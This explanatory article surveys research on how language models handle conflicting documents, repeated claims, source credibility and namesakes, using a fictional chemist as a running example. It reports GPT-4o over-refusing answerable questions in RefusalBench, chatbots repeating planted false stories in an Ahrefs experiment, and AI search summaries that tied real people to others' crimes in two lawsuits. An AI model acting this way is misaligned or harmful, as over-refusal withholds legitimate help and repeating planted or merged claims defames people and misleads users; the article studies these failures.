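| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 78% | 68% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92% | 57% | 81% | 53% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99% | 68% | 98% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 48% | 92% | 35% |

Both methods were less effective on real-world facts in all four models. One reason may be that fewer heads were specialised. In OPT-2.7B, an average of 14 of the selected heads supported only one of the two answers for invented people, compared with 7 for real-world facts. Pham and colleagues suggest that facts about real subjects are more entangled because those subjects appear throughout the pre-training text in uncontrolled ways. Even the real-world test was partly artificial, because the researchers created the conflicts by training the models on altered versions of real texts.

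These methods are far from a remedy for false biographies. Someone has to specify which answer to promote, and the methods would promote a false one just as well. The experiments also left out the model's other main components, which earlier research has linked to factual recall. In addition, the logit lens is known to be unreliable in early layers.

Pham and colleagues also looked for a set of heads that handles conflicts in general. The heads that recurred across cases switched at most 52 per cent of answers about invented people and 29 per cent of those about real-world facts, and usually far fewer. The researchers cautiously conclude that there is probably no dedicated mechanism for resolving conflicts. Separate circuits seem to retrieve each answer, and the circuit with the stronger signal seems to determine the response.

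This is close to the toy calculation, except that both scores now come from memory. Suppose a model has learned a famous person's true birthplace with a score of 6 and a widely copied false one with a score of 5.5. The false answer starts with a probability of 38 per cent, and a page that adds 4 to its score raises that to 97 per cent, the same as for the obscure person. A person's fame therefore does little to protect the true answer if the training text contained conflicting claims about that fact.

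## When the documents disagree with each other

Suppose a search returns both the newspaper profile that credits Berit Halvacre with the 2011 prize and the prize-giver's list that names someone else. To answer well, the model has to detect the conflict, choose the more reliable document and tell the user that the two disagree. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next, as these invented replies show.

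| Reply | Noticed the conflict | Chose the list | Told the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She won the 2011 prize." | Unclear | No | No |
| "Someone else won the 2011 prize." | Unclear | Yes | No |
| "The sources disagree about who won." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "A profile credits her, but the official list names someone else, so she probably didn't win." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches return contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

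### Signs of conflict inside the model

Yang and colleagues used ContextConflict, a set of 5,781 items, to study disagreements between documents. Three of its six conflict types have a right answer: misinformation, different dates and faulty reasoning. A balanced summary is the appropriate response to the other three, which are differing opinions, compatible answers at different levels of detail, and shared names.

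To find out whether a model detects a conflict, the researchers prepared consistent and conflicting versions of the same material and trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish them using the model's internal activity. For most types of conflict, the probe scored above 0.85 (chance is 0.5) in the middle and later layers. Conflicts over dates and shared names became detectable in earlier layers than misinformation and faulty reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

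Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless answered only 27.5 per cent of the misinformation questions correctly. As with unfamiliar names, a model can contain a usable warning signal and still give a wrong answer. The probe results call for some caution, though, because a probe can use any consistent difference between the two versions, such as the style of the added evidence.

### Choosing an answer

The table shows how often each model reached the right answer in the three types that have one.

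| Model | Misinformation | Different dates | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 68.0% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6% | 61.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.8% | 63.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.4% | 64.5% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.0% | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 19.5% | 24.8% |

Many of the misinformation items start from a scientific claim and real evidence about it. GPT-5 then wrote conflicting evidence in the same style, with citations that looked like references to experiments. A casual prankster would rarely go to that much trouble. On the other hand, a model may have learned the true finding in training, which would help it reject the false one. Training would not give it that help with Halvacre. GPT-5's lead is a little hard to interpret because it wrote some of the false evidence.

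All of these models have successors, which Yang and colleagues did not test. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, as did Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, but both studies measured whether a model reports a disagreement, not whether it chooses the right side.

### Which sources models favour

A model might choose between conflicting documents by who published them. The SMeL Test found that most models could use a good source over a bad one when the two conflicted, but its documents also differed in style. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed that difference. They made 7,440 pairs of fact tables about 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other subjects. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible, and no model could have learned either one.

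The sources were fictional too. They included government agencies such as a civil registry, newspapers with names like "The [town] Herald", private individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers asked 13 open models to choose between the two answers, first without naming any sources and then with a source for each table. Their measure was the change in probability:

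preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources)

For example, a model might give one of two birth dates a probability of 50 per cent when neither has a source. If that rises to 70 per cent when the date comes from a civil registry and the other comes from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first table.

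Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, and individuals and social media users least. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a table with any named source over one labelled "No source available". They also all tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

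This ranking is a sensible default, but it could be wrong about a private person. If a newspaper reports that Halvacre works at a university and she writes on her own page that she works for the water authority, she is the better source. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

They also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any conflicting facts. They compared these stated preferences with the models' actual choices in 195 cases, covering 13 models and 15 contrasts, such as newspaper against individual or older against younger person. In 139 cases, the model favoured the same source both times, but significantly more strongly when asked. In 38 cases, or about one in five, the model significantly favoured one source when choosing and the other when asked. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, favoured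 facts from younger people but rated older people as more credible. A chatbot's answer about which sources are reliable is therefore an uncertain guide to which ones it will follow.

A model given two conflicting, equally plausible tables without named sources has no basis for choosing between them, so Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". Most models gave this option a low probability, and the three OLMo 2 models gave it 1 per cent or less. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59 per cent. Naming the sources changed these probabilities only slightly for most models.

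### Repeated claims

The models' preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The accompanying table gives the average change in preference across the 13 models.

| Social media side | Number of users | Times the table appears | Average change |
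|---|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| Two users' identical tables | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One table credited to two users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |

Repeating the table influenced the models far more than attributing it to more people. Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. When it appeared once with two names above it, they kept to the government's version.

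The number of independent sources should matter more to someone weighing evidence. The earlier calculation assumed that a web page crediting Halvacre with the prize is 500 times as likely to exist if she won as if she didn't. If the odds that she won start at 1 to 10,000, one such page raises them to 1 to 20. If a second writer investigated separately and reached the same conclusion, that would multiply the odds by 500 again, to 25 to 1 in favour.

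If the second page is an unchecked copy of the profile, it is equally likely to appear whether or not she won, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 1 to 20. More unchecked copies don't change the odds either. A copy adds evidence only to the extent that whoever made it would have spotted a false claim and left it out.

Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, using the untrained model as a teacher. The training minimised

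L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ trained model without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ trained model with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answer probabilities. The first term keeps the trained model close to the original when nothing is repeated. The second teaches it to give the same answer when one of the tables appears twice.

The researchers trained the model on newspapers and individuals, tested it on government agencies and social media users, and prompted it to consider the sources. The effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. When the repeated claim had no named source, the effect fell from 45.9 to about 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government.

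That is a large improvement for one small model, but the setting was simple. The models chose between two tables without writing out any reasoning, and a program could have deleted the identical copies. On the web, copies of a claim about Halvacre would differ in wording, and some might add details. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether their method would work on copies like these.

### The first document

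The order of the documents also affects the answer. Yang and colleagues measured how much each document contributes to a summary using Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among contributors. Let v be the average log-probability per token that a separate scoring model gives to the finished summary after reading a particular set of documents. With only a profile and a list, the profile's contribution is

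½ × [v(profile) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(list)]

The formula averages how much the profile helps when it is the only document and how much it helps when added to the list. With more documents, the method averages over all possible combinations.

In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries about subjects that share a name, the first document received 69 per cent of the credit, compared with an equal share of about a third. For differing opinions, it received 35 per cent, compared with an equal share of a little over a fifth. The first document also dominated in the other six models, and shuffling the documents didn't solve the problem. A search engine might well put the Halvacre profile first, as the best match for the query.

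The researchers traced the bias to Llama's internal activity. They averaged the activity recorded when the model read each document alone, then compared this average with the activity when it read all the documents together. The combined activity was shifted towards the first document's throughout the network. Using a fifth of the data, they calculated the direction from the combined activity to the average, then added it to the model's activity while it answered the remaining questions.

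With steering at every token, Llama's accuracy rose from 27.5 to 35.4 per cent on misinformation and from 19.5 to 38.7 per cent on questions about dates. GPT-OSS-20B improved less, from 51.8 to 56.0 per cent on misinformation and from 63.2 to 64.1 per cent on dates. Its summaries of differing opinions became more even, but its summaries of answers at different levels of detail became slightly less even.

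The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it. It also pushes the model to use all the documents more evenly, which could give the mistaken profile more influence if it came second, after the prize-giver's list.

### When both accounts were true

Two documents can contradict each other without either being wrong. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search about vitamin D that returns a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. It calls these mutually contradictory, though the dates explain the difference. Suppose a 2009 article places Halvacre at a university laboratory, and her employer's current website lists her at the water authority. The website gives her current job and the article gives the one she had in 2009, so a biography should include both, with dates.

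Yang and colleagues attached dates to the evidence in many of their items to make the order of events clear. Six of the seven models did better on these questions than on misinformation, but even GPT-5 got nearly a third of them wrong. Most of the items required at least two steps of reasoning. Web pages are often undated, which makes the task harder.

People have trouble with changing facts as well. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their automatic conflict detector disagreed with the human labels. In 28 of them, the labels were wrong or unclear, sometimes because an answer had gone out of date.

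The two accounts of Halvacre's prize are harder to reconcile by date, because the winner for 2011 doesn't normally change. The dates would explain the disagreement only if something unusual had happened, such as the prize-giver withdrawing the award and revising its list after the newspaper published the profile.

### An official denial against detailed stories

In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025), an employee of the marketing software company Ahrefs describes a test in which he invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei and built it a website. He then published an official FAQ denying various rumours, and posted three false accounts on a blog, Reddit and the publishing site Medium. These accounts contradicted the FAQ and one another.

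The Medium article debunked some of the other false claims, then added new ones, including a founder named Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland. Gemini, Google's AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot all repeated claims from it. Gemini and Perplexity included planted claims in 37 to 39 per cent of their answers. The two ChatGPT versions did so in less than 7 per cent and cited the official page in 84 per cent. Claude kept replying that the company didn't exist, apparently because it never found the pages.

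Makosiewicz concludes that chatbots favor the most detailed story, even if it is false. His results fit that conclusion but also have a simpler explanation. The company said on its official page that it didn't publish sales figures, while the false accounts gave exact numbers. The only numbers available to a chatbot were therefore false, much as in the SMeL Test when the bad source was the only one with an answer.

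Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, objects that the research was not really about truth and lies, because the company was invented and its official statements were fiction too. Many of the questions were also worded as if false claims were true, which can affect the answer whatever the documents contain. Makosiewicz judged the answers himself, and Ahrefs sells a tool for monitoring what chatbots say about brands. The experiment shows that several products repeated a planted story despite an official denial, but it is weak evidence about why they did so.

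### Declining to answer

When two documents conflict and nothing favours either one, a model should decline to choose. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking questions that models could answer and introducing defects into the question or the documents. One of the six defects was contradiction, such as a company's revenue being given as both $10 million and $12 million. The model had to refuse and pick the right reason from a list of codes, unless the defect was slight enough to resolve.

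Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, refusing for the right reason in 73.0 per cent of the cases where it should have refused. With ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1 per cent. These figures combine all six defects, so they don't show how well the models handled contradictions alone. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

A model that correctly refuses a question may still give the wrong reason. With a single document, GPT-4o refused 88.4 per cent of the questions it should have refused, but also more than 60 per cent of those it should have answered. It gave the right reason for only 54.1 per cent of its correct refusals. Models often reported that information was missing when the real problem was something else. If a chatbot replied that it had no information about the 2011 prize, Halvacre's readers would not learn from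 it that a newspaper and the prize-giver disagreed.

Muhamed and colleagues treat refusal as the right response to a serious contradiction, while Yang and colleagues expect the model to identify the true answer where one exists. In the dispute over Halvacre's prize, refusing to answer would be too cautious, because the prize-giver's list is much better evidence than the profile. If two newspapers gave different birthdays for her and cited no source, refusing to pick one would be right.

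### Telling the user

The most direct test of whether models report a conflict is in *EnterpriseRAG*, by Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026). They tested 13 models on 309 questions with contradictory documents, mostly from specialised fields such as law, medicine and energy. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the conflict in 44.3 per cent of its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26.9 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 18.5 per cent.

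Some of the prompts included instructions for handling problems such as conflicting documents. All 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts with these instructions than without them. The researchers didn't assign the instructions at random, so the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways. But the instructions probably help, since the result was the same for every model.

Liu and colleagues found much less benefit. They had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B write short reports on 100 disputed topics, then checked each claim against every document. In all three models' reports, slightly more than half of the claims were supported by one document and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and mention conflicts lowered this share only from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent for Qwen.

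The scoring may explain much of the difference. A model might write that a profile credits Halvacre with the prize but the official list does not. This reports the conflict well, but if the scoring program splits the sentence into two claims, each may count as contradicted. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened when their instructions led models to attribute claims to separate sources, and they call the results suggestive.

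Pan and colleagues tested newer and larger models on disagreements between sources that the models had to recall from memory. One question asks for Mother Teresa's reported birth date, which different websites give as 26 or 27 August 1910. Kimi K3 gave both accounts for 52.4 per cent of the 1,094 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 50.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol for 45.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 for 44.2 per cent. In most other cases, they gave only one account. Giving one account might sometimes be the better answer, since the researchers checked that both accounts had reliable sources, not that both were true. The test also doesn't show how these models would behave if they were given both sources.

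A chatbot could also check its draft against the documents and revise it. Liu and colleagues tried this with four models on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. On questions where the check found a conflict, the models corrected 37 to 74 per cent of their wrong answers and made 2 to 4 per cent of their right answers wrong. One model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, although importing and selling it are not. It changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

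## When two people are taken for one

Suppose an employer's website lists Berit Halvacre as a chemist who has worked in its laboratory since 2006. According to a newspaper's court report from 2014, Berit Halvacre, a bookkeeper aged 52, went to prison for stealing from her employer. As accounts of one life, the two records contradict each other. If two women have the same name, both records can be accurate. (The bookkeeper is as fictional as the chemist.)

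A chatbot that treats this as a conflict between sources will try to pick the more reliable one. It will then either accept the newspaper's report and wrongly call the chemist a thief, or accept the employer's account and reject a real conviction. The first mistake may be more likely, since several newspapers may cover a trial and models tend to favour claims that appear more than once.

The chatbot could also accept both records and merge them: "Berit Halvacre, a chemist at the regional water authority since 2006, went to prison in 2014 for stealing from her employer." Each half of that sentence has an accurate source, but together they give the chemist a false criminal history. The merged sentence also creates a new accusation, because "her employer" now means the water authority, and nobody accused either woman of stealing from it.

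### Keeping each fact with its owner

A researcher would first list the people the records might describe, here a chemist and a bookkeeper or, less probably, one woman who did both jobs, and then compare the dates, places and occupations. Different occupations or towns don't prove much, because people change jobs and move. Dates are stronger evidence. If the chemist signed laboratory reports every month of 2015 while the bookkeeper was in prison, they are two people.

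Finally, he would assign each fact to the woman it describes. The conviction and the age go with the bookkeeper, and the laboratory job and the two papers go with the chemist. A third page might mention only that a Berit Halvacre once ran a marathon. He couldn't assign that fact to either woman without another detail connecting it to one of them, so a biography of the chemist should leave it out.

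### Documents about different subjects with one name

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested whether models can keep apart documents about different subjects that share a name. They built 36,098 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list such subjects. Each question came with short extracts about at least two subjects with the same name, and each subject had its own correct answer.

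One question asks in which state Judge Day was born. The extracts cover Charles Bernard Day, born in Alabama, Edward William Day, born in Rhode Island, and William Louis Day, born in Ohio. The researchers sorted replies into five categories:

- complete, which gives all three judges' full names with their states
- partial, which does this for only one or two of them
- ambiguous, such as "Judge Day was born in Ohio"
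- merged, such as "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio"
- no answer

The table shows the results when every extract was relevant. GPT-4 answered 500 questions and the other models 7,220.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 25% | 12% | 21% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 42% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 32% | 15% | 21% | 5% |
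| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 34% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 47% | 19% | 20% | 7% |

All five models merged different subjects in about a fifth of their replies. The researchers asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, and Llama 2 7B answered from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The dates belong to two men, Joseph Grundy and Felix Grundy, and the gap of nearly a century between the terms makes the error easy to notice.

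The models could read the extracts well enough one at a time. Lee and colleagues scored how much of each right answer a reply contained along with the name identifying its subject. The models scored 0.76 to 0.84 out of 1 with a single extract, but only 0.23 to 0.47 with all the relevant extracts, partly because some stopped after one answer. Two worked examples of complete answers raised GPT-4's share of complete replies to 59 per cent and cut its share of merged replies to 13 per cent. The same examples left Mistral's share of merged replies at 19 per cent and made Llama 2 7B slightly worse overall.

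These models are all old, and the questions cover lakes, temples and albums as well as people. The test was also easier than the web in one respect, because each extract carried a Wikipedia title that identified its subject, such as "Lake Whitney (Texas)". Pages about two Berit Halvacres would probably have the same heading. Yang and colleagues found that the newer Llama-3.1-8B still relied mostly on the first document in such cases.

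Merged biographies can also go undetected by the scores researchers use to find errors. FActScore checks each fact separately, so every fact in a merged biography could pass if the source used for checking doesn't distinguish between the two namesakes. Lee and colleagues mention Chiang and Lee (2024), who sought to improve FActScore by studying biographies generated from documents about several people with the same name.

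### Choosing between similar scientists

A model may also confuse people with different names. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether this happens even when the model has learned the facts that distinguish them. They collected Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names and looked for the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them.

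In the Scientist QA test, a model has to choose which of two scientists fits a description. One description is of a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. The test has 2,925 such questions, and the models had no web search.

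| Model | Wrong scientist | Both facts right | Wrong scientist when both facts right | Wrong scientist with both profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 0% |
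| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 0% |

Depending on the model and setting, 36 to 80 per cent of the errors came on questions where the model had both facts right. Ignorance therefore can't explain all of them. Some of that apparent knowledge may be luck, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but luck is an unlikely explanation for Gemini, which got both facts right on almost every question. (Gemini also helped to write the test, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the others.)

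When a model had only one of the two facts right, it chose wrongly more often if it missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist than if it missed the fact about the right one. This was true for every model and setting. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning chose wrongly 46 per cent of the time in the first case and 32 per cent in the second.

### The pull of familiar associations

Hu and colleagues explain these errors by associations that the model learned from frequent patterns in its training text. Text about special relativity mentions Einstein so often that a model might choose him over Enrico Fermi even when the description is of a physicist who did not formulate the theory. They express this as

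P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ [π(wrong) / π(right)] × [c(wrong) / c(right)]

Here π is how common each candidate's association is in the training text, c is how strongly that association leads to its answer, and ≳ means "roughly at least".

The derivation assumes that the description favours neither candidate once the model has their names. That can't be true in general, since every model in the test chose the right scientist more often than not. An appendix relaxes the assumption by letting the description strengthen or weaken each association by a factor of up to B. The wrong scientist is then certain to be favoured only if the wrong association is more than B² times as common as the right one. If B is 5 and the wrong association is 100 times as common, the odds still favour the wrong scientist by at least 4 to 1, provided that both associations lead to their answers equally strongly.

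Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which was the case in 61 per cent of the questions, so a general preference for famous names does not explain the errors. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning got 8.2 per cent of those questions wrong, compared with 13.5 per cent of the rest. One likely reason is that models have learned more about famous scientists, including the facts that rule them out. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from narrower associations, such as those between a person and a university or an award. They could not inspect the training text to check, and they don't claim that frequency is the only cause.

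All eight combinations of model and setting missed the same ten questions, eight of which depend on a university or an award. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models share associations. It could also mean that some of the official answers are wrong, because a profile may leave out a degree or prize that the scientist has.

The errors are hard to detect from the model's behaviour. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.53 at separating right choices from wrong ones, barely better than chance. A checker that could consult both scientists' profiles after the model answered scored 0.99.

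To see whether the problem extends beyond scientists, Hu and colleagues wrote another 1,500 questions, 500 each about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer on 7.2 per cent of the questions about athletes, 9.6 per cent of those about musicians and 17.4 per cent of those about buildings. It had both facts right for 85 per cent of the questions in each group. The researchers report these results only for GPT-5.2, and they don't give the share of its errors that occurred when it had both facts right.

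In all of these tests, the two candidates had different names, so the model had a separate starting point for recalling facts about each and could answer by writing one of the names. If both people were named Berit Halvacre, the model would have only one starting point, and writing the name would not show which one it meant. This might cause more confusion, but the study contains no evidence on it. The near-perfect results with both profiles supplied are also less reassuring than they look, since each profile was a tidy list of facts under a distinct name.

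### Two lawsuits over confused names

Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran, sued Microsoft in July 2023. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains that searching for his name on Bing produced a short summary that combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, one of the "Portland Seven", who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the complaint, quoted in BCLP's *AI and your business libel risks*, the summary linked to the other man's Wikipedia page. The false statement about the veteran apparently came from accurate information about the other man.

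The two first names are spelled differently, but people miss the difference too. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, calls the plaintiff "Jeffrey". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* separates Battle's claim from suits over outright hallucination because his involves two real documents about people with similar names. By contrast, there was no known namesake in the stories about Arve Hjalmar Holmen's supposed murders.

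In October 2024, the federal court in Maryland sent Battle's dispute to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold. BCLP says the outcome may never be known.

The evidence of confusion is weaker in the case of Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada. In December 2025, he said that a First Nation near Halifax had confronted him with a Google AI Overview and cancelled one of his concerts, as rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reports. The First Nation later apologised publicly. According to his lawsuit, the overview falsely stated that he had been convicted of offences including sexual assault and internet luring involving a child, and that he was on the national sex offender registry.

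MacIsaac has said that the claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to The Canadian Press' *Alleged defamation Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac files lawsuit against Google* (2026). If he is right, a shared surname was enough for the mix-up. His explanation is plausible, but no report cited here includes confirmation from Google.

MacIsaac filed a $1.5 million claim in Ontario in February 2026, according to the radio station 105.9 The Region (2026). He ended the lawsuit on 29 July, and neither he nor Google immediately responded to requests for comment (Ridder, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*). The court therefore did not decide whether the summary had defamed him or how Google's system had produced it.

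### Details that identify and details that mislead

A true detail in the question can help in two ways. A search for "Berit Halvacre water chemist" should rank the staff page above the court report, and the model can then compare the word "chemist" with each document it receives. The detail is much less useful if a document identifies the person only by name. If a report says that a Berit Halvacre went to prison but gives no age, town or occupation, nothing in it shows that she isn't the chemist.

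Describing the person you mean is probably safer than ruling out the person you don't. In the scientist test, the deciding facts were often things that someone had not done, and the models sometimes followed the familiar association anyway. A user who writes "not the Berit Halvacre who went to prison" puts the prison sentence into the context, while "the water chemist" does not. Hu and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of wording, so this advice is only a reasonable guess.

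False details about a person are more dangerous when someone else has the same name. If a user asks, "What was the chemist Berit Halvacre convicted of?", a search may return a genuine court report about another Berit Halvacre. A chatbot that checks whether the conviction happened will find that it did, so it also has to check whether the chemist was the person convicted.

A question can also combine details of two real people into one who doesn't exist. "Berit Halvacre, the chemist born in 1962" has one woman's job and the other's probable year of birth. A good reply would point out that neither woman fits both details and ask which one the user means. Lee and colleagues' questions contained no such details, and the descriptions in the scientist test always fitted one of the two candidates, so neither study measured how often a model would notice the mismatch. Models often accept false claims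 in a user's question, and here each half of the description would match a real document.
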